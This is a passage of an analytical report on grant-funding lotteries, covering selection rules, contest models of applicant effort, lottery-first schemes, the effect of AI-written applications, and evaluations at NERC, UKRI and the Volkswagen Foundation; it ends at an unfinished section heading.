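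But it can conflict with the validity rule. If the funder considers a proposal clearly better whenever its score is even slightly higher, the validity rule requires a strict ranking, and a tiny change in score can then reverse a decision. The funder can avoid this by calling a proposal clearly better only when its score is more than 1/w higher, which is half the scale in the example. With a gap that large, either the better proposal is certain to win or the worse one is certain to lose. Alternatively, the funder can enforce a stricter validity rule and give up the guaranteed cap.

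### Which rule suits which funder

| Method | What it needs | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by score | Scores the funder trusts | Loss of expected quality | Any limit on a decisive vote |
| Threshold lottery | A pass or fail for each proposal | Leanings among proposals above the bar | All information about which of those are better |
| Swiss rule | Best estimates and ranges | False precision at the funding line | Stability and a little expected quality |
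| Odds matched to the probability of being among the best | A trusted probability model | Leaving near-equals with no chance | A little expected quality |
| MERIT | Ranges only | Being badly wrong about the ranking | Stability, and information about how far ranges overlap |
| Clipped Linear Lottery | Scores on a meaningful scale | Large effects from a single review | Some expected quality, and sometimes the validity rule |

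Goldberg and colleagues recommend MERIT to funders that don't trust the numbers on their review forms, and the straight line to those that mainly want to limit the effect of any one review. Limiting that effect is closer to a check on individual taste, but the limit applies to each score rather than each reviewer, so a reviewer's leanings can still add up across many proposals. Reviewers could also still help a favourite proposal by exaggerating its score, though by less, and Goldberg and colleagues have not studied how reviewers would behave under the rule.

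Both methods are harder to use when a single grantmaker judges each proposal alone. MERIT needs a range, which one score doesn't provide, so the grantmaker would have to supply it, and an overconfident grantmaker could avoid the draw by making every range narrow. The straight line still works with one score, but at a slope of 2 the grantmaker could move a proposal from certain rejection to certain funding by raising its score by little more than half the scale. The slope would have to be less than 0.5 to keep the grantmaker's effect on any one proposal below 50 percentage points, and the chances of proposals with perfect and zero scores would then differ by less than 50 points.

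## What a lottery does to the effort of applying

A selection rule also affects the proposals, because researchers decide how much work to put in based on what it takes to win. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) analyses a survey of American professors in which those who sought grants expected to spend about seven hours a week doing so, or 15% of their working time. If a lottery reduced that effort, the time saved might make up for funding slightly weaker projects.

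### The contest model

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) analyses grant competitions using the economic theory of contests, in which people spend effort to win a prize and the losers don't get their effort back. The organiser of a programming contest gets programs from the entrants, but a research funder has little use for proposals except to find the best ideas.

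The model has four steps:

1. Each researcher has an idea with scientific value v, which the funder cannot see.
2. The researcher chooses how strong a proposal to write. A proposal of strength x costs c(v, x), measured as the research the applicant could have done instead. Stronger proposals cost more, but a good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one.
3. Reviewers rank the proposals, with some error.
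4. The funder pays for the top share p.

Each researcher picks the strength that gives the highest payoff:

payoff = (v + v0) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x)

Here η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, v0 is the private benefit of winning, such as a promotion, and k is the share of the effort that the researcher recoups because writing sharpens the idea. The chance of winning depends on the strength of the other proposals, so each researcher's effort forces the others to work harder.

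Suppose 100 researchers have ideas worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and the funder has ten awards. Assume for simplicity that reviewers make no mistakes, a proposal of a given quality takes everyone the same effort, and v0 and k are zero. The ten best ideas win. The researcher whose idea is worth 90 would put in effort worth up to 90 to get an award, so each winner must match that. The awards fund research worth 955, and the winning proposals take effort worth 900.

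Now suppose the best 40 proposals enter a draw for the same ten awards. The best idea left out of the draw is worth 60, so a one-in-four chance of funding it is worth 15. The 40 researchers can therefore keep the others out by each putting in effort worth 15.

| | Competition for 10 awards | Draw of 10 from the best 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who write a serious proposal | 10 | 40 |
| Effort by each | 90 | 15 |
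| Total effort | 900 | 600 |
| Value of the research funded | 955 | 805 on average |
| Net gain | 55 | 205 |
| Net gain if winning also brings prestige worth 20 | −145 | 5 |

The smaller prize reduces each person's effort, but more people make the effort, so the total saving comes from the lower bar for qualifying. In the last row, every winner of the competition still has a net personal gain, but science loses more from proposal writing than it gains from the grants.

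The net gain per award from an ordinary competition shrinks as awards become scarce. In this example, it is 20.5 with 40 awards and 5.5 with ten. With a single award, the winner would spend effort worth 99 to fund an idea worth 100. In a draw among the best 40, the net gain per award stays at 20.5 however many of them win. Gross and Bergstrom proved for the full model that a draw among the top 40% of proposals has the same net gain per award as a competition that 40% of applicants win.

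They also ran the model with imperfect reviewers who judged weak proposals more accurately than strong ones. As the success rate fell below 50%, the effort wasted per award grew faster than the value of the research. Reviewers' errors helped when awards were scarce, because top researchers had less reason to keep polishing their proposals.

### How far to trust the model

Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data, and the results depend heavily on how the value of ideas varies. If the ten best ideas in the example were worth ten times as much, the competition would fund research worth 9,550 for the same effort of 900, while the draw would fund research worth only about 2,950 on average. If a funder is looking for a few exceptional projects and its reviewers can recognise them, it should therefore be wary of the model's case for lotteries.

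The best quality bar also depends on the mix of ideas. If 100 researchers had ideas with values spread evenly from 1 to 100, a draw among all of them would do best, because nobody would need to put any effort into competing and the average idea would be worth 50.5. But if 60 of the ideas were worthless, a bar that excluded them would take almost no effort to clear and would more than double the average value of the funded ideas. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that a competition works best when it weeds out poor ideas without trying to distinguish among the good ones.

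The model also assumes that researchers know their odds and respond to them, and that a lottery attracts the same mix of ideas as a competition. The second assumption looks doubtful after the British Academy's 70% rise in applications. The model leaves out the time reviewers spend.

Two episodes fit the prediction that applicants' effort depends on the stakes and not on the application form. In 2014, Australia's medical research council halved the length of one of its application forms, and researchers then spent more time applying. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation added a short preliminary round, partly to reduce applicants' workload. The total workload barely changed, and the divisions later dropped the preliminary round.

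Neither episode involved a lottery, and Gross and Bergstrom knew of no data comparing the efficiency of lotteries and competitions. In New Zealand, where few proposals qualified for the draw, three quarters of surveyed applicants said the draw had not changed how long they spent on their applications.

### When writing a proposal is useful in itself

Gross and Bergstrom assumed that writing a proposal gives researchers benefits worth a third of the effort, but this assumption doesn't change the amount of waste in their model. The formulas in their appendix imply that researchers who benefit from writing put more effort into it, until the effort not offset by those benefits is as high as before.

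Myers studied a different kind of benefit, the benefit to society that researchers ignore when deciding how hard to work, such as ideas in a proposal that other people can use. In his simplest model, ten identical researchers competing for a grant worth 100 to the winner each put in effort equivalent to 9, or 90 in total. A free draw is better if society gains less from each unit of effort than the researcher gives up. If society gains more, the competition is better, and making it fiercer helps.

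The survey offers some evidence that this effort is useful. Among the 2,640 professors Myers analysed, those who planned to spend more time seeking grants did not plan significantly less research, after he allowed for the money they expected to raise. Those who planned more teaching or administration did plan less research. Myers also cites an earlier survey in which researchers said that 38% of the time they spent preparing proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. However, his data are forecasts of the next five years, and only 3% of the professors invited completed the survey.

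Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2018) studied a Swiss grant competition, in work summarised by the Swiss university EPFL. Scientists who took part went on to publish more whether or not they won, and winning did not further increase their individual productivity. But it is hard to rule out that scientists apply when their research is already going well.

Even if proposals are useful on average, the last hours of polishing may not be. In his larger model, Myers assumes that the first hours of thinking about an idea are worth more to society than the hundredth hour on the proposal. A lottery is most likely to save those last hours.

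### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

A lottery-first scheme limits effort more directly by letting only some applicants write a full proposal. In the example with 100 researchers, the funder could draw 25 at random and fund the best ten. About 40% of those drawn would win, so each winner would spend about 60, and the total effort and net gain would be roughly the same as in the draw among the best 40. The main difference is that reviewers would have far fewer proposals to read.

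Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education has tried holding the lottery before applicants write full proposals. Its Freiraum ("open space") programme pays up to €400,000 for new approaches to university teaching. In 2024 it received 6,033 expressions of interest and drew 500 from the 5,792 that were eligible. The applicants drawn had seven weeks to write a proposal of up to 9,000 characters. Two peers and a student reviewed each of the 461 proposals submitted, and the foundation funded 152. An eligible applicant's chance of funding was about 2.6% before the draw and 30% after winning it.

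Luebber and colleagues compared the programme's 2023 and 2024 lottery rounds with its first round in 2022. They already favoured the design, which Luebber, Krach and colleagues had proposed on the basis of simulations in *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first*.

| | 2022, no lottery | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of applicants | 40.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Women's share of funded applicants | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
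| Funded applicants | 234 | 174 | 152 |

The share of applicants who were women rose by about 10%, and their share of awards rose by about 23%. The number of women funded fell from about 89 in 2022 to 72 in 2024 because the foundation made fewer awards. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) incorrectly described the 23% increase as a rise in the number of funded projects led by women.

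Nobody assigned applicants to the two procedures at random, and the 2022 round was unusual. The foundation accepted full proposals in the order they arrived and closed the portal after 600. That rule favours people who can drop everything to write, so women's share may have risen because the foundation ended it rather than because of the lottery. The foundation also added a second peer reviewer in 2023. The increase in women's share of awards is also statistically fragile. It passes the usual threshold only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an increase but not a decrease.

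The other main result, a 68% saving, comes from comparing the scheme with a hypothetical conventional competition. Luebber and colleagues used surveys of working time to estimate that the 2024 round cost €4.2 million, mostly in applicants' time. They estimated that reviewing full proposals from everyone who wanted to submit one would have cost €13.1 million, about a quarter of the €50 million budget.

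That second figure implies about 4,200 full proposals, based on how confident applicants were that they would have written one without a draw. Fewer than 4% of those proposals would have won one of the 150 awards, and many people might not have applied at those odds. If half as many had applied, the saving would have been just over a third, and with about 1,300 proposals there would have been no saving. The estimate of 72 hours per proposal comes from 81 applicants who had already won the draw and so had a much better chance of funding.

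Most of the time applicants spent on the lottery scheme went into expressions of interest. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending almost 11 hours on each one, although a better text could not improve their odds in the draw. Across 6,033 entries, this comes to roughly 65,000 hours, compared with 36,000 for 500 full proposals. Some of the time spent on entries probably went into planning projects, but a simpler entry form might save more time than any other change.

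In a survey of applicants, 49.6% preferred the scheme to a conventional competition and 47.8% preferred the competition. More than 80% favoured the scheme for the amount of work involved, but only 35% thought it fairer and 25% expected it to fund better projects. The survey went only to people who had chosen to enter, and about 16% of them replied.

Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected, but this does not show how many better ones the draw eliminated. Any idea, however brilliant, had a 91% chance of going unread. Krach acknowledged this risk to Times Higher Education, and Luebber replied that there is little evidence that other systems are better at finding brilliant ideas.

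### When AI writes the application

These arguments assume that a strong application takes a lot of work, which is becoming less true. *Rebuilding the Assessment System* (Salter and Salandra, 2026) reports that four in five applicants to Innovate UK, the British agency that funds business innovation, now use generative AI to prepare their bids. AI agents can write an entire application from a researcher's past work and the funder's criteria. Geraint Rees of University College London says in *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (Times Higher Education, 2026) that "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero".

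Making proposals easier to write would not by itself reduce waste in the contest model. If AI halved the work needed to reach any given standard, researchers would aim for a higher standard and lose as much research time as before. The model assumes that good ideas are easier to write up than poor ones, so the waste could even grow if AI made all ideas equally easy to write up. With Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative figures (perfect reviewers, a 15% success rate and the best possible idea worth 1), this change would lower the net gain per award from about 0.18 to 0.10.

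Applicants put in less effort only if extra work stops improving their chances. Rees thinks proposals are moving toward this point, with the worst getting better while the best stay the same. Applicants would then save time, and the argument that lotteries prevent wasted effort would be much weaker. But reviewers could no longer take a well-written proposal as a sign that its author had a good idea or had thought hard about it.

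More people also apply when applications take less time, because an application that takes a tenth of the time is worth making at a tenth of the odds. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships. Rees and his co-author James Wilsdon think AI is a likely cause but say they cannot yet prove it.

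Other causes certainly contribute. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60% as Projected Success Rate Falls* (2026) reports 7,710 applications for the European Research Council's latest grants for early-career researchers, with fewer than 5% expected to succeed. The council had widened eligibility from 2–7 years after the doctorate to 0–10 years. Applications had already risen by 22% the year before, according to ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025).

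Salter and Salandra point out that assessing an application takes as much work as it ever did. The burden is therefore moving from applicants to reviewers, whose time is not included in the contest model. A threshold lottery saves reviewers little work, because they still have to judge whether every proposal meets the threshold.

The quality threshold may also come to exclude very few applicants. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5% of proposals for Marie Curie fellowships now score below the 70% threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. They argue that reviewers can no longer make fine distinctions and that funders should consider lotteries. But if a funder drew lots among all proposals above that threshold, about 95% of applicants would enter, and the scheme would be close to a full lottery.

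Some evidence suggests that AI-assisted proposals are more conventional and, at one agency, more successful. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined confidential proposals from two American universities along with published awards. They estimated AI use from the wording of the abstracts and compared proposals by the same researcher. Proposals with more signs of AI were closer in content to work the same agency had recently funded. At the NIH, the chance of funding was four percentage points higher with high AI use than with low use, but they found no such link at the National Science Foundation.

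These are correlations, and the proposals date from 2023–2025, before agents could do most of the work. If reviewers do favour conventional AI-assisted proposals, a draw would remove that advantage within the pool, but it could not bring back unusual ideas that researchers had already dropped or made more conventional.

A lottery-first scheme handles the volume better because the funder decides in advance how many proposals its reviewers will read. In the German comparison, two peer reviewers for each of 4,200 proposals would have needed about 16,000 hours, against about 1,900 hours for 500. The funder would still save this time if AI made proposals effortless to write. The scheme is weakest at the entry stage, where an AI agent could submit thousands of expressions of interest, each with the same chance as one that a researcher had considered for a week. The funder would need to verify identities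 and strictly limit how many times each person or team can enter. Freiraum already excludes near-identical entries from the same group.

In Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), Rees and Wilsdon instead urge funders to put less weight on written proposals and more on the track records of applicants and their teams, with AI helping to compare them. Gross and Bergstrom also considered rewarding past work, since the effort of competing would then go into research, but they warned that it could make successful researchers ever more successful. It would also give newcomers less chance to prove themselves.

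In October 2026, UKRI began introducing eight measures to deal with AI and high volumes of applications, including interviews for riskier awards and having applicants review one another more often. None is a lottery, although the people running each call will have more freedom to choose how applications are assessed. UKRI is also testing whether its own staff can reject applications before any expert reads them, which would give individual officials more influence over what gets funded.

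## How much influence the draw takes from a decision-maker, and at what cost

A draw reduces the influence of whoever judges the proposals, but how much depends mostly on which proposals that person lets into the pool.

### One grantmaker and 100 proposals

Suppose a grantmaker ranks 100 proposals and has money for 20. Half of the proposals are of a kind she favours, say laboratory experiments, and the two kinds are equally good on average. A judge without this preference would fund about ten of each. She puts 13 favoured proposals in her top 14 and seven in the next 12. Her top 20 include 18 favoured proposals.

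| Rule | Favoured proposals in the pool | Favoured awards, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Fund her top 20 | No pool | 18 |
| Fund her top 14 and draw 6 from the next 12 | 7 of 12 | 16.5 |
| Draw 20 from her top 40 | 28 of 40 | 14 |
| Draw 20 from her top 60 | 38 of 60 | 12.7 |
| Draw 20 from all 100 | 50 of 100 | 10 |

The second row is a funding-line lottery. The 13 favoured proposals at the top are certain to win, and the draw adds 6 × 7/12 = 3.5 on average. The next two rows are threshold lotteries, in which the winners have, on average, the same mix as the pool. Favoured proposals make up 70% of her top 40, so they win 70% of the awards.

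Without a lottery, the decision-maker's leaning produces eight more favoured awards than an impartial judge would make. The funding-line lottery removes only 1.5 of those eight, while the draw from 40 removes half and the draw from 60 removes two thirds. A draw preserves any bias in the pool, so the quality bar matters more than the draw. If she admitted only her top 26 proposals, about 15.4 of the 20 winners would be favoured. If a colleague without her leaning chose the pool of 40, it would contain about 20 favoured proposals and the draw would fund about ten of them, as many as a full lottery would, but with the weak proposals excluded.

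She may also care about one particular project, perhaps a former student's. Under a ranking or a funding-line lottery, she can guarantee it an award by placing it near the top. In a draw from 40, the most she can give it is an even chance. But she can still reject any project she dislikes, because a proposal outside the pool has no chance at all. Threshold lotteries therefore limit favours much more than they limit vetoes. (The Clipped Linear Lottery limits both, since it caps how far one review can move a proposal's odds in either direction.)

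These figures are averages, and a funder holds each draw only once. With 28 favoured proposals in a pool of 40, about nine draws in ten would fund between 12 and 16 of them. An unlucky draw could leave the awards nearly as lopsided as her own ranking would have made them, and nobody could tell from one round whether the lottery was working.

### The price in expected quality

The draw also dilutes whatever the grantmaker gets right. To estimate the cost, measure scores and true quality in standard deviations from the average proposal. If both follow a bell curve and their correlation is ρ, then

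average quality of the winners = ρ × average score of the winners

The top 20% of scores average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 40% average 0.97. A draw gives everyone in the pool the same chance, so winners drawn from the top 40% also average 0.97.

The reliability figures for British reviewers give a ρ of about 0.43 for one reader and 0.63 for the average of three.

| Rule | Average score of winners | Average quality, one reader | Average quality, three readers |
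|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 20 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Fund the top 14 and draw 6 from the next 12 | 1.37 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Draw 20 from the top 40 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Draw 20 from the top 60 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Draw 20 from all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one reader, ranking produces winners whose average quality matches that of a proposal at about the 73rd percentile. Drawing from the top 40 lowers this to about the 66th. The draw loses 31% of the benefit of selection, however good the readers are. Better readers produce a larger benefit, so the same percentage is a larger loss. The draw lowers average quality by 0.27 standard deviations with three readers and by just under 0.2 with one. The funding-line lottery loses only about 2% of the benefit.

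These figures hold only if disagreement between readers is the only source of error. If readers share a mistaken belief about what makes good research, ρ is lower and the loss from a draw is smaller. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall found a weak link between NIH scores and citations, which implies a correlation of about 0.1. At that level, the loss from drawing from the top 40 would be only 0.04 standard deviations. The correlation is probably higher for grant selection in general, because this estimate comes only from grants that had already won with good scores.

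A grantmaker who investigated each proposal for days and reached a correlation of 0.8 would lose more, about 0.35, by drawing from her top 40. The loss could be far larger if a few projects were worth many times more than the rest and she could recognise them.

### Whether the trade is a good one

In the example, drawing from the top 40 halved the effect of the grantmaker's leaning and gave up less than a third of the benefit of selection. This seemingly good trade-off depends on the invented numbers, in which her favoured proposals cluster at the very top of the list.

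Suppose instead that she adds the same bonus to every favoured proposal's score, just large enough to put 18 of them in her top 20. If scores otherwise follow a bell curve, her top 40 would then include about 32 favoured proposals, and a draw would fund about 16 of them. This would remove roughly a quarter of the slant, with the same 31% loss. The funding-line lottery would barely change the result, funding 17.8 favoured proposals on average.

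Adding readers does better than the draw on both influence and quality, at least when only one person has the leaning. If two colleagues who are as erratic as the grantmaker but don't share her leaning also score every proposal, the top 20 by average score would include 14 or 15 favoured proposals instead of 18. That is a bigger reduction than the draw from 40 achieves in this version of the example, and average quality goes up. The disadvantage is the extra reading, equivalent to 200 more proposals.

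A funder could also use three readers and then hold a draw among their top 40, which would fund about 13 favoured proposals, with an average quality of about 0.61. One reader achieves almost exactly the same average quality by ranking without a draw, so the two extra readers make up for the quality lost to the draw. If all three shared the leaning, averaging their scores would do little to correct it, and a draw would be more useful.

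### What happened at NERC

The nearest thing to a real test comes from Britain's Natural Environment Research Council. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* analyses four rounds of a funding-line lottery in 2023 and 2024, with about 600 applications and 110 awards, and compares them with a similar number of applications to the schemes the lottery replaced. It examines gaps in success rates between groups of applicants and does not measure any one assessor's influence, so it tests how a draw affects leanings in a panel's collective decisions.

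Success rates were about 2 percentage points higher for men than for women, about 9 points higher for white applicants than for others, and about 7 points higher for applicants with no declared disability than for those with one. The size of these gaps was partly luck, because when UKRI simulated the draw many times, the gaps were more typically larger, at about 4, 12 and 8 points.

These differences amount to very few grants. Only about 60 applicants were from ethnic groups other than white, so the three-point difference between the actual ethnicity gap and the more typical one is about two awards.

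The analysts tested whether chance could explain the gaps by randomly shuffling the applicants' characteristics 10,000 times and recalculating the success rates. Chance was unlikely to have produced the ethnicity gap of about 16 points under the old schemes, but it could plausibly have produced any of the three gaps under the new one. All three gaps were smaller than before, but chance could also explain the reductions. Even if nothing had changed, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that all three would shrink.

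UKRI (2025) nevertheless concludes that the new scheme probably showed less bias, since the gaps were typically about half their previous size. It warns against crediting the lottery for this, because NERC had also simplified its scoring and merged separate schemes for new and established researchers. The comparison is also between different years, so other things may have changed.

The analysts also examined what a larger draw would have done. They first added the top-rated proposals, which NERC had funded automatically, and then every proposal that scored at least 7, the minimum for funding. Even this largest draw had little potential to narrow the gaps, because applicants from the under-represented groups were disproportionately likely to score below 7, which would have kept them out of the draw.

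As in the invented example, the gap in success rates already existed when the draw began, although the cause may be different here. The gap does not prove that assessors were prejudiced. Universities choose which applications to send to NERC under a quota, and proposals from different groups may have differed in ways the data do not record.

In *Reliability, bias and randomisation in peer review*, Hulkes, Brophy and Steyn (2025) simulated reviewers' scores and varied how much of the decision was random. Randomisation could reduce bias, but bias was "rather insensitive" to the kind of lottery funders usually run. Randomisation could also make decisions less accurate. One measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which falls when undeserving proposals win or deserving ones lose.

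NERC's lottery may still have been worth holding. The UKRI analysis describes it as cheap and easy, and suggests that small effects could add up over a large portfolio of grants. The lottery had so little potential to change the pattern of awards that the numbers don't support a much stronger claim.

### Why the Metascience Unit was unconvinced

In June 2025, the UK Metascience Unit reported on its own simulations and trials of partial randomisation. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to suggest that the method is a "highly impactful and effective tool in funding policy".

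Coe gives two reasons in his account of the report. First, the process that decides which proposals reach the draw has plenty of inefficiencies and selection problems of its own. Second, close scores still carry some information. If one proposal is 0.2 of a mark ahead of another, there is presumably some difference between them, and if a funder can ignore 0.2 of a mark, it is unclear why it could not also ignore one mark, or ten.

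The first reason is sound, and both the example and the NERC analysis support it. But it is a reason to improve the bar as well as to avoid relying on the draw. A funder could widen the pool or have different people decide who enters it.

A funder can estimate how much the gap between two proposals' scores matters. Suppose three reviewers score each proposal, and their average scores have a reliability of 0.4 and a standard deviation of one mark. The table shows the chance that the higher-scoring proposal of a pair is actually better, and the expected quality lost by tossing a coin between the two instead of funding the higher-scoring one.

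| Gap in average score | Chance that the leader is better | Cost of tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 of a mark | 55% | 0.04 of a mark |
| 1 mark | 72% | 0.2 of a mark |
| 2 marks | 88% | 0.4 of a mark |

Score differences do not become meaningful at any sharp point, but a funder can decide how much quality it is willing to give up and set the limits of the lottery pool accordingly. It can ignore a gap of 0.2 between scores and still act on a gap of two.

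The Unit's critics still have to concede that the draw causes a small loss, 0.2 of a mark, so it has to provide some benefit that ranking does not. The evidence is poor for the most obvious benefit, saving time. The Research on Research Institute interviewed leaders from six funders that had tried lotteries, and Times Higher Education reported that those who had used the method felt the time saved was negligible. One said it might shorten panel meetings but called this a "tiny advantage", and another said that a lottery cost more to run because reviewers took longer to decide which projects should enter it.

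The remaining benefits, fairness between near-equals and a limit on individual influence, are harder to measure, and a lottery at the funding line provides little of either. The UK Metascience Unit was judging this kind of lottery, since it defines partial randomisation as a draw among fundable applications near the budget cut-off. Its verdict applies less to a threshold lottery like the British Academy's, where nearly half of the rejections come from the draw. Such a lottery could have a much larger effect, but it could also lower expected quality much more if the assessors can tell good proposals from adequate ones.

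### A pilot in which the draw eliminated nine proposals

A year later, an evaluation of another British scheme was more favourable. In *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme*, Davé, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) studied a £65 million programme for research that spans the subjects of more than one UKRI council. They list partial randomisation among several practices that improved the assessment and that UKRI could adopt in its ordinary schemes.

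In a funding-line lottery, a panel can bypass the draw by calling every proposal it likes outstanding. The design prevented this by limiting how many of the best full proposals each panel could place in the top band, which UKRI funded outright. The limit was half of the success rate UKRI expected for the round. If a panel found more proposals that deserved the top band, lots decided which of them got it.

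In the first round, 18 of the 36 awards went to proposals in the top band, and UKRI drew the other 18 by lot from the 27 proposals in the band below. The draw decided half of the awards but eliminated only nine proposals, after the panels had already rejected 125 of the 170 full proposals. Assessors had read 899 outline applications at the start, and the draw accounted for about 1% of the failures among them.

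Officials had more effect than the draw did. After the outline stage, the scheme's project board promoted 44 applications from the second band to the full-proposal stage. Its stated reasons were to even out success rates between panels (33 applications) and to balance them across regions and groups of applicants (11). Promotion did not guarantee a grant, but the draw applied to only 27 proposals, so it could do little to check decisions made among hundreds.

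The second round had no draw because the budget covered all 32 proposals in the top two bands. Panels had a limit on the number of proposals in the top band but no minimum for the second, so the size of the pool depended on how generous they were. The rules would have let them keep the pool small to avoid a lottery, though nothing suggests that they did.

Most of the people Davé and colleagues interviewed leaned towards a positive view of the method, some because they thought it removed bias and others because they saw no better way to separate very similar proposals. Some assessors thought that stricter scoring would make the draw unnecessary, and a few applicants said the draw put them off applying.

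Panel chairs seem to have become more favourable to the draw. In the first round, their answers were spread evenly from extremely satisfied to dissatisfied. In the second, 70% said that the draw added value and helped to counteract bias, although that round had not used one. They may have understood the rules better by then, because UKRI first surveyed them before publicising the process. Their approval is evidence that experienced assessors can accept a lottery, but not that the lottery reduced bias, which a single draw among 27 proposals would be too small to show.

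### UKRI's reforms of autumn 2026

According to the foreword to the evaluation, UKRI is already including such practices in its policies, but the eight measures it announced in September 2026 do not include a lottery. The measures are part of an effort to at least halve grant processing time by 2031. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision", a description most people would not apply to drawing lots.

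Programme directors will be free to choose an assessment method, so a lottery could still be introduced. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, expects this freedom to take several forms. A director could use it to hold a draw or to rely more on her own staff's opinion, but the announcement doesn't require either.

Besides testing rejection of applications by its own staff, UKRI will make more use of limits on how many applications each university can submit. When it capped applications in the second round of the cross-council pilot, universities considered 1,060 internally and submitted 576. Davé and colleagues report that the cap had no major effect on the mix of applications and introduced no bias related to applicants' personal characteristics, though some interviewees worried that universities would play safe. If a university or an official does favour certain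 applications at this stage, a later draw will not correct for it.

Having applicants review one another more often would reduce individual influence without a lottery. In the UK Metascience Unit's trial, nine reviewers reached a reliability of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.84. By the formula above, funding the top 20 of 100 proposals would then give an average quality of 1.17, nearly twice what one reader achieves, and each reviewer would supply only a ninth of a proposal's score. The trial also took about three months less than a typical UKRI call. But the calculation assumes that applicants review their rivals honestly, and this kind of review doesn't protect against a preference that most applicants share.

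## Using random awards to test a grantmaker's judgement

A lottery dilutes a grantmaker's taste, but random awards can also help a funder find out whether that taste was insight or error. If the funder draws lots fairly among enough proposals, the winners and losers will be alike on average in everything that came before the draw, including things nobody recorded, such as the applicants' ambition. This similarity is useful, as Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023) explain in *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?*, because nobody can observe the same researcher both with and without a grant. After a fair draw, the losers as a group show roughly what the winners would have done without the money, so the average difference between the groups estimates what the grant changed.

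That comparison tests the effect of the grant but provides little evidence about the grantmaker's judgement. To learn whether her choices added anything, the funder has to compare projects she chose with projects selected at random, all of them funded. The invented figures below, for the quality of each group's research a few years later, show how the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions.

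| | With a grant | Without a grant | Added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects she would choose | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Projects she would pass over | 55 | 35 | 20 |

Her favourites do better, 70 against 55, so she can recognise strong research. But the money makes twice as much difference to the projects she would pass over, because her favourites would have done fairly well anyway. A funder can't see this difference from the results of its grants alone.

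Filling in the whole table requires refusing some of the grantmaker's favourite proposals at random. Mutz and colleagues describe a plan by the economist Adam Jaffe to do this with separate draws for high-priority and marginal proposals, giving the high-priority ones better odds. They doubt that a funder with enough money could turn down its best proposals for the sake of an experiment. Most tests therefore leave part of the table empty.

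### A draw among qualified proposals

The simplest test uses an ordinary threshold lottery. Some years after the draw, an evaluator collects the same information about winners and losers, as in the New Zealand study of 88 researchers. The British Academy plans a larger comparison but has not yet published results.

The lottery would also test the grantmaker's judgement if she privately ranked the proposals in the pool before the draw and the funder locked the ranking away. Because the draw is random, the winners represent the whole pool, and the funder can later check whether the ones she ranked highly did better. The ranking takes her an hour or two and doesn't change any proposal's odds. If the funder also had results for the losers, it could check whether grants made more difference to the proposals she preferred.

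Some losers will find money elsewhere, which makes the grant look less valuable than it was. Stafford and colleagues advise deciding in advance how to handle these cases. Losers also have little reason to answer a funder's questions years later, so Mutz and colleagues recommend that every applicant agree, when applying, to provide data.

### A parallel track

A funder can instead let a jury and a draw choose from the same pool:

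1. The jury removes the proposals that are not good enough. The rest form the pool.
2. The jury chooses its favourites.
3. The funder draws the same number of proposals from the whole pool, favourites included.
4. Both groups receive money on the same terms.
5. Evaluators compare the results without knowing who chose which project.

If the projects the jury chose do better than those drawn at random, the jury's judgement added something. The drawn projects represent the average of the whole pool, so they include some that the jury also chose. Evaluators can exclude these and compare the jury's choices only with drawn projects that it passed over. If the jury chose a fifth of the pool, this makes the expected difference a quarter larger and so easier to detect. Every project in the comparison received a grant, so the comparison cannot show whether the money helped.

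The Volkswagen Foundation used this design from 2017 in Experiment!, its scheme for speculative ideas. Grants were worth up to €120,000 over at most 18 months, and the jury read short, anonymous proposals. Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* reports that, for the first draw, the foundation received 594 applications and its staff shortlisted 119. The jury rejected 34 of those and chose 17 favourites, one of them because a member used a "wild card" to overrule the others. The foundation then drew 17 from a drum holding all 85 proposals that the jury had not rejected. Five of those drawn were already among the jury's favourites, so the foundation made 29 awards. Research Professional News, however, described a draw from only the proposals that remained after the jury's choice.

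The foundation had doubled the number of grants on offer, so the jury could fund as many favourites as in earlier years. That probably made the experiment easier to accept. The foundation awarded 117 grants in the four rounds with a draw, about half of them by lot (Röbbecke and Simon 2023, *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*).

### What the foundation learned

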